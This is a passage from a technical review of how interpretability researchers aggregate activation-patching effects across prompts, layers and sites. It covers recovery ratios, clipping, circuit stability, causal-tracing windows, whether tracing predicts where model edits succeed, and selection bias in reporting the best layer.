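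Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. Their 87% for the IOI circuit comes from an average logit difference of 3.56 in the full model and one 0.46 lower in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this measure "logit difference recovered" and first define it for a single prompt, as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. The definition doesn't subtract a corrupted score, so the denominator is small whenever the full model barely prefers one name to the other. Miller and colleagues calculated both averages and found that the mean of ratios was substantially higher, so the published 87% is the more conservative figure.

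Miller and colleagues also found that recovery varied widely across prompts. It reached tens of thousands of percent on a few, and even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Recovery was consistently higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary ... John") than when it came second. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that overshooting on some prompts may compensate for failures on others.

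*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* considers this kind of variation mostly harmless. It measures unfaithfulness, the absolute difference between 1 and the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces. Unfaithfulness reached about 20 on one subject–verb agreement prompt, which tests the choice between a singular and a plural verb, even though the circuit came from that prompt alone. Scores this high typically occurred on prompts where the full model's behaviour was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model was generally smaller on those prompts, so the circuit had not failed badly there.

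Small denominators are a convincing explanation for the extreme values, but a less likely one for the wide spread that Miller and colleagues found in the middle half of the values, because GPT-2 small gives the correct name a clearly higher logit than the other name on most IOI prompts.

*Demystifying Variance* recommends the ratio of means, partly because circuit discovery itself selects edges by their average scores. This is sensible for a single summary number, but the paper's own results suggest a drawback. The most important edges contributed much more when the model's behaviour was strong, while the minor ones changed little, so the scores were spread more evenly over the edges when the behaviour was weak. A circuit of fixed size therefore captures a smaller share of the behaviour on prompts where the behaviour is weak. The ratio of means gives these prompts the least weight, so it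 mainly describes the prompts on which the behaviour is most concentrated.

### Clipping each prompt's recovery

Another way to control extreme values is to clip them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* sets any recovery below 0 to 0 and any recovery above 1 to 1, then averages over prompts. Its simplest statistical guarantees require scores with fixed limits. The paper also argues that extreme values may come from interventions that put the model in an unnatural state.

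Clipping at zero gives a positive score to a site that does nothing on average. Suppose that incidental differences between prompts scatter an inert site's recovery around 0, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. Clipping raises the negative half of the values to 0 and leaves nearly all the positive half alone:

Clipped mean ≈ 0.2 / √(2π) ≈ 0.08

Adding prompts will not remove this bias. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the clipped mean would be about 0.005, so the inert site would appear to have an effect 15 standard errors above zero. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the clipped mean would be about 0.20.

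Clipping also hides sites that work against the behaviour. A site with a mean recovery of −0.3 and the same standard deviation of 0.2 would have a clipped mean of about 0.006, so it would look even less active on a heatmap than the inert site. The negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit could disappear from a heatmap this way. A site that restores the whole behaviour on average would score only 0.92, because values above 1 could no longer offset those below it.

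In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads had clipped scores between 0.959 and 0.972. The bias at zero can't explain scores this high, since at most about 4% of prompts could have scored 0. The upper limit makes the test stricter, because overshooting on one prompt can't compensate for a shortfall on another. But a prompt where a patch did serious damage would count the same as one where it did nothing. A range such as −1 to 1 would also provide the fixed limits needed, and would let noise around zero cancel. The paper already uses that range for the difference between two circuits' scores.

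### How much effects vary between prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's mean effect as an estimate from a limited sample of prompts. To measure how much the effects vary from prompt to prompt, they first calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on every prompt, for IOI and for Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean.

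This variability is moderate compared with the examples above, although they describe it as high. Site B, with an effect of 3 on a tenth of the prompts, has a standard deviation three times its mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean.

Exact effects take a lot of compute to calculate, so most circuit discovery uses approximations. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates an edge's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the output metric. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Much of the variation in a typical circuit discovery study may therefore come from the approximation rather than the model.

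Méloux and colleagues then tested how this variation affects the final circuit. For each task, they created 100 bootstrap datasets by randomly sampling the original prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole discovery procedure on each dataset. They used EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

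For GPT-2 small on IOI, the average overlap between circuits was 0.67, the same as for two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges. The overlap on IOI was only 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 for its instruction-tuned version. GPT-2 small had an overlap of 1.00 on subject–verb agreement, but its circuit for that task was a single edge. The average over all models and tasks was 0.56, well below the 0.8 that the researchers tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

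The figure for GPT-2 small on IOI may be too pessimistic. When Méloux and colleagues used newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts instead of bootstrap samples, the overlap rose to 0.88 and 0.89. Resampling should change a mean about as much as drawing new prompts, so the experiments probably differed in some other respect, such as the number of prompts. The Jaccard index also counts all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core could score poorly because its least important edges keep changing, as the researchers acknowledge.

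### Mean or median

The same study tested whether the choice of aggregation function changes the circuit. The text compares the mean with the median, but the tables use the labels "sum" and "median". A sum over prompts ranks edges in the same order as a mean. The method suggests that these labels refer to pooling over prompts, although the paper does not say so explicitly.

The table below compares EAP-IG circuits that differ only in this setting. The study reports how much each circuit overlaps with a common reference circuit, and the overlap between the two can be worked out from those figures. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

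| Model and task | Edges with sum | Edges with median | Overlap | Circuit error of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 7 | 11 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 7 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 16 | 10 | at most 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 25 | 21 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

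The choice made no difference for GPT-2 small on IOI, the most studied case in the field. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on the same task, the two circuits shared only two edges. But both disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither is a good account of how the model performs IOI. The Greater-Than result is more troubling, because two almost entirely different circuits each matched the model on 80% of prompts.

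Circuit error doesn't show which summary is better. On Greater-Than, the instruction-tuned model's circuits had the same error of 0.20 under five settings, with between 10 and 23 edges. Perhaps circuits this small have little influence on the answer, whichever edges they contain. If the mean and median disagree, a researcher would learn more from the distribution of effects for the disputed edges.

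### Reducing the noise in each score

*Demystifying Variance* traces part of the instability to how EAP-IG scores an edge on a single prompt. EAP-IG moves the input in small steps from the corrupted version to the clean one and records the gradient at each step. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's activation. This gives every step's gradient equal weight, even if nearly all of the change in activation happened in a few steps.

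The paper proves that this can rank edges in the wrong order. In its example, an output is the sum of two branches. The first changes the output by 2/3 and the second changes it by 1. The first branch's activation moves fastest in the middle third of the path, where the output does not respond to it. EAP-IG still counts that movement in the first branch's score, which ends up about 11% higher than the second's, although the first branch's true effect is a third smaller.

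The proposed remedy, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step and sums the results. In the example, this recovers the two effects exactly. The researchers tested it by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. Across two GPT-2 models, two Pythia models and three tasks, circuits from different samples overlapped about as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, or more.

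CEAP did not consistently produce more faithful circuits. A method can return similar circuits every time and still miss edges that matter, so the improvement in stability is not evidence that the circuits are more accurate. CEAP also does not reduce variation that arises because the model processes different prompts differently.

### Noise or several mechanisms

Repeating a patch on the same prompt pair normally gives the same result, so variation in exact patching effects comes from differences between prompts rather than from measurement noise in the usual sense. Some of these differences are incidental, such as which names a sentence contains, but others may lead the model to use a different mechanism.

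The standard deviation does not distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose a dataset has ten templates with ten prompts each, and a site has an effect of 3 on ten of the prompts and no effect on the rest. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.9 whether those ten prompts all come from one template or one comes from each. Calculating a separate mean for each template would distinguish the two cases without extra runs of the model.

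*Demystifying Variance* identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups that corresponded to different sets of templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. Averaging over all the templates can therefore produce a circuit that the model doesn't use for any of them.

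The circuit for one prompt can fail on another. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and", which needs a plural verb, had an overlap of only 0.13 with the circuit for "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular one. On the second prompt, the full model gave correct verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than incorrect ones, while the first prompt's circuit gave incorrect forms 22 points more. This is a single example, and the prompts differ in verb form as well as template, so it doesn't show how often changing the template alone makes a circuit fail.

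Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and varied only how common the tokens were. Their main task was to copy a token from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. The circuits looked specialized for different bands, and those for rare tokens were larger.

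When they tested each circuit on the other bands, however, the apparent specialization had no reliable effect on performance. The edges specific to one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions from the same band also produced different circuits, which suggests that several sets of edges work equally well and each extraction finds one of them.

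A negative result like this is informative only if the tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the tests found differences in both the edges and the edges' function. The tests could still have missed small advantages on the main task, and they did not cover specialization at particular token positions.

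These findings are compatible with those of *Demystifying Variance*, because changing a sentence's template alters its grammar, whereas changing word frequency does not. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran their experiment on subject–verb agreement, the task on which *Demystifying Variance* found two groups of templates, and the circuits again transferred between frequency bands. On this evidence, averaging over different words is safer than averaging over different sentence structures.

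## Combining layers: averages, sums and sliding windows

Averaging over prompts leaves one number for each combination of layer and token position. Researchers often reduce these numbers to one score for the whole model or one value per layer by taking the maximum over positions, averaging or summing the layers, or patching several layers in the same run. All of these methods discard information about location, and patching several layers also changes what the experiment measures.

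### The overall score in CausalGym

In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues applied every feature-finding method separately at each layer and each region of the sentence, such as the subject or the verb, on each of 29 tasks. They used 400 examples to find the feature's direction in the residual stream and 100 others to test it. If A(l, r) is the average log odds ratio over the test prompts for layer l and region r, a method's score on a task is:

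Overall odds ratio = mean over layers l of [ maximum over regions r of A(l, r) ]

The order is therefore an average over prompts, a maximum over regions within each layer, and a mean over layers.

The formula takes this form because the residual stream is the only route from one layer to the next. If a feature of the prompt affects the output, information about it must be present at some position after every layer, and a good method should be able to find it there. Taking the maximum over positions avoids penalizing a method for finding nothing at positions that don't carry the feature, and averaging over layers penalizes it for failing at some depths.

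This works well for ranking methods, though the scores were not meant to locate a feature. On Pythia-1B, DAS scored 10.74, linear probes (classifiers trained to read the feature from the activations) scored 3.66, and random directions scored 0.03. CausalGym's control tasks show that part of DAS's lead comes from its flexibility.

The reasoning doesn't apply to attention heads or MLPs, because a single layer can carry out a particular step alone. If one head has an effect of 3 and the best head in each of the other 11 layers has none, averaging the best head's effect across layers gives only 0.25.

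### Taking the mean or the maximum first

Suppose a model has three layers and a prompt has three positions. A feature starts at position 1 and moves one position to the right in each layer. Patching a layer and position where the feature is present has an effect of 6, and patching anywhere else has no effect.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Maximum over positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
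| Layer 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean over layers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

CausalGym takes the maximum over positions in each layer and then averages over layers, which gives 6. Averaging over layers first gives 2 for each position, so the maximum is 2. If the feature had been at position 3 in every layer, both orders would give 6. A feature that moves and one that stays in place can therefore both score 6 on CausalGym's measure.

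The maximum of the means cannot exceed the mean of the maxima, because the best position in each layer scores at least as high as any fixed position. The two are equal only if some position is best or tied for best in every layer. A gap between them suggests movement between positions, although selection bias can also produce a small gap.

Reversing the order does not solve the problem, as a few more patterns show:

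| Pattern of effects | Mean of maxima | Maximum of means |
|---|---|---|
| 6 at a different position in each layer | 6 | 2 |
| 6 at position 1 in two layers, then at position 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 at position 3 in every layer | 6 | 6 |
| 2 at position 3 in every layer | 2 | 2 |
| 18 at one position in one layer, 0 elsewhere | 6 | 6 |

The maximum of the means is 2 for both a strong feature that moves and a weak one that stays in place. Neither measure distinguishes a steady effect of 6 from an effect of 18 in a single layer. Reporting both numbers helps, but readers need the grid to see where the feature is.

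### Features that move between positions

Arora and colleagues published such grids for two tasks in Pythia-1B, and in both the features move between positions in the sentence from layer to layer. One task tests whether the model expects "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" and "some" after the same sentence beginning with "The". The effect of the negation moves from the first word to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. At each of these stages, patching the position that holds the feature changes the model's preference between "any" and "some".

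The other task uses a filler-gap dependency. "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of" needs a word such as "him" to follow, but if "who" replaces "that", the sentence can end there. The effect again passes through several positions, including the "the" after "that" or "who", the main verb and the final token.

Grids from earlier in training show why the overall score is a poor guide to the mechanism. After 1,000 training steps, the effect of the negation was at the first word in all but the last layer, and also at the main verb. The auxiliary "has" became important by step 2,000 and "that" by step 3,000. The model first learned a direct route and then added intermediate positions. This corresponds to a change from the second pattern to the first in the simplified table above, and the mean of the maxima is 6 for both.

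Saying that this feature is "at the auxiliary verb" would be correct for only some layers. The intermediate layers also had effects at several positions at once, so even listing the best position in each layer would oversimplify the route.

### Sliding windows in causal tracing

Researchers can also combine layers before measuring anything, by patching several of them in the same run. Meng and colleagues did this in causal tracing, their name for activation patching with Gaussian noise. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer usually had a negligible effect, unlike restoring the residual stream. They therefore restored ten neighbouring layers at a time and plotted the result near the middle of the window:

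Window effect at layer l = P(correct) with layers l − 4 to l + 5 restored − P(correct) in the corrupted run

Moving the window along by one layer gives the next value on the curve. In GPT-2 XL, the highest average for MLPs was 6.6 percentage points, at the last subject token in the window centred on layer 17. The highest for attention at the same token was 1.6 points.

A value plotted at layer 17 is the joint effect of ten of the model's 48 layers. If only layer 15 had any effect, every window plotted from layer 10 to layer 19 would include it, and the curve would have a plateau ten layers wide. A window can therefore make a narrow peak look broad, as well as making a weak one look strong.

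Here too, it matters whether the maximum is taken before or after averaging. The correct answer's average probability was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. When Meng and colleagues took the best MLP window for each text and then averaged, the probability rose to 23.6%, recovering 82% of the loss. When they averaged over texts first and then took the best window, it rose to 15.0%, recovering 35%. For most facts, some window of ten MLP layers at some position was nearly enough to restore the answer, but no single window worked that well for all of them. Their published map averages first, which is the more conservative order.

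Windows can also shift a peak. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. With a window of ten layers, the value at layer 5 came from restoring layers 1–10, but the value at layer 1 came from restoring only layers 1–5, because the window extended past the start of the model. This favoured layer 5 over the layers before it. As the researchers reduced the window, peaks that had clustered at layer 5 moved towards layer 1, and peaks at layer 24 moved towards layer 28.

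### Windows compared with sums

Zhang and Nanda tested how much of the peak came from restoring the layers together. They patched each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL separately at the last subject token, then added up the effects of neighbouring layers. With a window of five, for example, the sum for layer 4 adds the effects of layers 2 to 6. If the layers' effects were additive, this sum would equal the effect of restoring all five at once.

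Instead, restoring the layers together gave a higher peak. With Gaussian noise and probability, the settings used in the original study, the ratios were:

| Window | Peak from joint patching ÷ peak from summed single layers |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

The single-layer curve had only a weak peak, around layer 15. Summing its values alone makes that peak taller, and the ratios in the table are in addition to this increase.

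Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. One is that the window exaggerates a weak peak because it blocks corrupted information from passing through the patched layers. Suppose two layers would each add 2 to the logit difference, but restoring the first makes the second cancel half of the first's contribution. Patching the first layer alone gives 1 and patching the second alone gives 2, for a total of 3. Patching both gives 4, even without any joint computation, because fixing the second layer's output prevents the cancellation.

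The other explanation is that the layers together perform a computation that none of them can do alone. If so, a single-layer map would miss the mechanism and the window would be the more informative experiment, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, whose output needs both A and B.

Part of the gap could also come from the probability scale. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 8% and each of five layers adds 0.2 to its logit, with no interaction between them. Each layer alone raises the probability by 1.6 percentage points, for a sum of 8.0. Together they raise the logit by 1 and the probability by 11.1 points, 1.39 times the sum. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found peaks at least 20% higher with joint patching across combinations of metric, corruption and window size, some of which used logit difference rather than probability.

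The ratios alone cannot show which explanation is right. Patching pairs of layers would help, as would comparing the ratio at the peak with the ratio elsewhere. If joint patching raised the whole curve by the same factor, the peak would be higher but the effects would look equally concentrated. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers, using windows only when the individual effects are small, and describing any windowed result as the effect of the whole window.

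Meng and colleagues had further evidence for the MLPs' role that did not depend on a window. They restored the residual stream at one layer while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Doing the same with the attention outputs produced no such change. This supports a role for MLPs somewhere in the middle of the model but does not single out one layer.

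Researchers still use windows. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also restores ten layers at a time when tracing MLPs and attention, because one layer's contribution is too small to recover the answer. Its models have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, so a ten-layer window covers a larger share of each model and locates the effect less precisely.

### Does the traced layer predict where editing works?

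Meng and colleagues tested their map by changing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), writes a new association into one MLP layer, such as the Space Needle being in Paris. They tried it at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and edits to the middle layers generalized best to paraphrases, peaking at layer 18. They took the match with their tracing results as evidence that the middle layers store the facts.

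Both sides of that comparison were averages over many facts. Suppose half of the facts trace to layers 5–10 and the other half to layers 10–15, while every fact is easiest to edit at layer 10. The average tracing curve will peak at layer 10, where editing works best, but knowing where a particular fact traces to would not help in choosing where to edit it.

Hase and colleagues therefore made the comparison fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, and traced each one with a window of five MLP layers. They took the maximum over tokens at each layer, which gave one curve per fact. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score:

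Rewrite score = (P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing methods that targeted layers 4–9 could still change them.

The researchers also used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained (R²). They repeated this for other editing methods and other goals. One goal, designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, was to make the model give the correct answer even when noise corrupts the subject.

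| Goal and editing method | R² from choice of layer | R² from tracing effect | R² from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact, ROME | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Insert a false fact, fine-tuning one layer | 0.756 | 0.062 | 0.758 |
| Erase a fact, ROME | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Give the answer that the noised prompt produced, ROME | 0.294 | 0.017 | 0.310 |
| Give the correct answer from a noised subject, fine-tuning five layers | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

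Once the layer was known, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation, in the case designed to resemble tracing. Results were similar with a window of ten layers, when using the effect at the last subject token instead of the maximum over tokens, and in GPT-2 XL.

Most of the variation behind the 0.947 figure probably comes from ROME's failure at layer 28, the last layer tested. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer, which left little for tracing to explain. This ceiling effect doesn't account for the other rows, though. When ROME had to reproduce the answer from the noised prompt, the choice of layer left about 70% of the variation unexplained, and tracing explained less than 2% more.

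Facts with broad tracing curves might also have hidden a relationship, since almost any edit would hit a layer that matters. Hase and colleagues therefore checked the 74 facts with the most concentrated effects, where at most three other layers reached half of the maximum. For these facts, adding the tracing effect raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929.

### How to interpret the mismatch

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows something different from editing, not that it is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact during a run, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the output. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues also used tracing to identify the last subject token, which was the best token for editing on average.

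Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, so successful edits across many layers fit their hypothesis. But if an edit works at many layers, its success at one of them isn't good evidence that the original fact was stored there.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that successful edits can be misleading evidence of where a behaviour is located. They started from an earlier method that uses probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then steers those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. With the original form of steering, steering the selected heads worked much better than steering random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. These edits were often as effective on 16 random heads as on the selected heads, and about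 as effective as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model.

They then tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them could each match the fine-tuned model on their own, and none of the five had a high probe score. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still have some connection to truthfulness. But a researcher who tested only one of the five successful heads could have reported a near-perfect edit at a single site and wrongly concluded that truthfulness was located there.

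A more constructive response is to look for a different part of the mechanism. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the output. Causal tracing selects components for their effect on the output, so it can select the extraction stage, where edits may fail when a prompt uses the fact in another way. For facts about athletes, the paper instead targets the MLP layers where a probe becomes much better at identifying the athlete's sport. On this view, the results of Hase and colleagues are evidence against one way of choosing which components to edit, and localization could still be useful for editing.

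### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly supports the practical conclusion that researchers should measure which layer is best to edit. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared the layer chosen by causal tracing with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On the WikiBio dataset, rewrite accuracy was:

| Model | Layer chosen by tracing | Best single layer | Best layer for each example |
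|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.689 | 0.826 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.682 | 0.854 | 0.930 |

The best single layer has an advantage in this table because Datta and colleagues chose it using the test data. They also chose a layer using separate data, with a method they developed that compares each layer's gradients for the old and new answers. In GPT-2 XL, that layer scored 0.748, which is still better than tracing but by a smaller margin than the best single layer. WikiBio was also an unusually hard case. On CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues introduced, the same model scored 0.942 with tracing and 0.959 with the gradient method. Tracing did better than choosing a layer at random, so it provides some useful information.

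On most of the other datasets, using one fixed layer worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each example. This fits the regressions by Hase and colleagues, in which the choice of layer mattered far more than where tracing located an individual fact.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* appears to give a more favourable result. In the model LLaDA, the rank correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, another masked diffusion model, it was only 0.33, because editing still worked well in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. The researchers chose their editing layers by trying them. The 0.98 correlation compares two curves averaged over different sets of facts, so it doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. It shows that the same part of LLaDA is best on average for both tracing and editing, but it doesn't show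 whether tracing an individual fact helps to edit it. Neighbouring points on the curves also come from overlapping windows, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced causal tracing on Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3–10 for editing, where holding the MLPs fixed had the largest effect relative to holding attention fixed. As a precaution, it also compared eight candidate bands of layers directly, using the same 1,000 facts for each.

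One reason for the weak relationship at the level of individual facts may be that a single trace is unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three prompts:

| Prompt | Layer found by tracing |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

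If wording often moves the peak this far, a trace from one prompt is a noisy measure of where the model stores the fact, and that noise would weaken any correlation with editing success. Averaging traces over several paraphrases of each fact would test this. Three prompts about one landmark can't show how common the problem is, but they are enough to show that the peak of a single trace can't be taken as the place where the fact is stored.

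*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether localization helps to remove knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) describes the paper's finding as similar to that of Hase and colleagues, in that successful unlearning does not come from targeting the parameters that a localization method selects.

*LACUNA* also notes that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, which limits all of these comparisons. In LLaDA and Dream, two other localization methods had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with causal tracing, but methods that share a bias can agree and still be wrong. In *LACUNA*, researchers choose which parameters will store the knowledge before the model sees the data, so they can check a method's answer against a known location. A method that fails this test is hard to trust elsewhere, but passing is weaker evidence, because a model trained without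 this constraint may spread facts across its layers in ways the test doesn't reproduce.

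## Reporting the best site

Researchers who want one number from a grid of layers and positions often report the largest effect in it. This can introduce selection bias, which testing on more prompts reduces. Readers can also easily misread a high maximum as evidence that the behaviour is concentrated at the best site, and testing on more prompts doesn't prevent that.

### Why the largest estimate is too high

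Each site's mean effect is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. By chance, some estimates are too high and others too low, and picking the largest favours those that are too high. Suppose that no site has any effect, and that all the estimates have the same standard error and independent, normally distributed noise. The expected maximum is then a multiple of the standard error that depends only on the number of sites:

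| Number of independent sites | Expected maximum, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1.6 |
| 72 | 2.4 |
| 144 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

If a site's effect on the logit difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, then 100 prompts give a standard error of 2 / √100 = 0.2. The best of 72 inert sites will have an average effect of about 0.48, which a researcher would call statistically significant if they treated the site as one picked in advance.

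With 400 prompts the expected maximum falls to 0.24, and with 10,000 to about 0.05. The number of sites matters less. Doubling the sites from 72 to 144 raises the expected maximum by only 10%.

The bias is smaller when the sites' errors are correlated, as they usually are when researchers test every site on the same prompts. An unusually easy prompt raises many estimates together without favouring any one site. If every pair of sites has an error correlation of ρ, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 72 sites, it falls from 2.4 standard errors with no correlation to 1.7 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.8 when ρ is 0.9.

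Real differences between sites also reduce the bias. If one site has a true effect of 3, the rest have none, and the standard error is 0.2, that site scores highest almost every time and its score is right on average. The bias is largest when many sites are nearly tied.

Comparing maxima between conditions can mislead when one condition has noisier estimates. Suppose that all 12 layers of a model have a true effect of 5 in both conditions. If the standard error is 0.2 in the first condition and 0.6 in the second, the expected maximum is 5.3 in the first and 6.0 in the second, so the second appears to have a stronger effect only because its estimates are noisier.

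### How large the bias is in practice

The bias can be very small. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes to read properties such as a word's last letter from the activations of 16 language models. They tested 12 layers with 800 examples per task, and evaluated each third of the data at a layer chosen using the other two thirds. Picking the best layer on the test data would have raised average accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. They had decided in advance that only a difference above 0.03 would concern them.

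A rough calculation gives inflation of a similar size. At an accuracy of 70%, 800 examples give a standard error of 0.016, so taking the maximum over 12 equally good layers with independent errors would inflate the reported accuracy by about 0.026. The actual figures were lower, presumably because the layers differed in quality and made many of the same errors.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found a larger difference in models of brain recordings. They compared the layer with the best test score with the layer that scored best on separate validation data:

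Selection penalty = highest test score of any layer − test score of the layer chosen on validation data

Over 36 combinations of model, dataset and initialization, the penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. One dataset had only 159 test recordings from four people, so large chance differences between layers are unsurprising. Besides selection bias, the penalty can include a real loss, because noisy validation data can lead to the choice of a layer that really is worse.

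Jeon and colleagues also examined the common claim that a middle layer represents a property better than the output layer. When researchers pick the best layer on the test data, and the output layer is one of the candidates, the layer they pick can never score below the output layer. In 9 of the 36 combinations, a middle layer appeared to be ahead when chosen this way, but the layer chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output layer. A middle layer kept a clear advantage in 11 combinations.

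Picking a new best layer for each condition can also change the question. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured how much worse probes performed when medical text was not in textbook style. The average gap in area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.095 with the best layer for each style and 0.160 with one layer chosen on textbook text alone. More data would not necessarily bring the two figures together, because different layers may really be best for different styles. The larger gap is the relevant one for someone who has to choose the layer before seeing the new text.

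### What a maximum leaves out

The three-by-three table in the discussion of combining layers has an effect of 6 at three sites, one in each layer, and a maximum of 6. The maximum would also be 6 if only one site had that effect, or if all nine did. Even with unlimited data, the maximum alone could not distinguish these cases, because its true value is 6 in all of them.

Several measures describe concentration more directly. If E(s) is the mean effect at site s, T is the sum of the effects over all sites and no effect is negative:

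- Best site's share = largest E(s) / T
- Sites needed for 80% = the smallest number of sites, counting from the largest effect down, whose effects add up to at least 0.8 × T
- Entropy = −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) = E(s) / T. With natural logarithms, exp(entropy) is the effective number of sites, which is 1 if one site has all the effect and n if n sites share it equally.
- Gap to the runner-up = largest E(s) − second-largest E(s)

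The table below applies them to four patterns with the same maximum:

| Effects at nine sites | Maximum | Best site's share | Sites needed for 80% | Effective number of sites | Gap to runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 at one site, 0 elsewhere | 6 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 6 at one site in each layer, 0 elsewhere | 6 | 33% | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 6 at one site, 3 elsewhere | 6 | 20% | 7 | 8.7 | 3 |
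| 6 at all nine sites | 6 | 11% | 8 | 9.0 | 0 |

Unlike the other measures, the gap to the runner-up measures how clearly the best site beats the next one. A large gap compared with the standard error is good evidence that the best site really is the best, but weak evidence that the other sites matter little. In the third pattern, for example, one site has twice the effect of any other, but 80% of the total effect comes from the other sites.

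These measures also depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. Splitting a layer's attention into 12 heads will usually lower the best site's share even though the mechanism hasn't changed, so shares are comparable only between analyses that divide the model in the same way.

### Negative and overlapping effects

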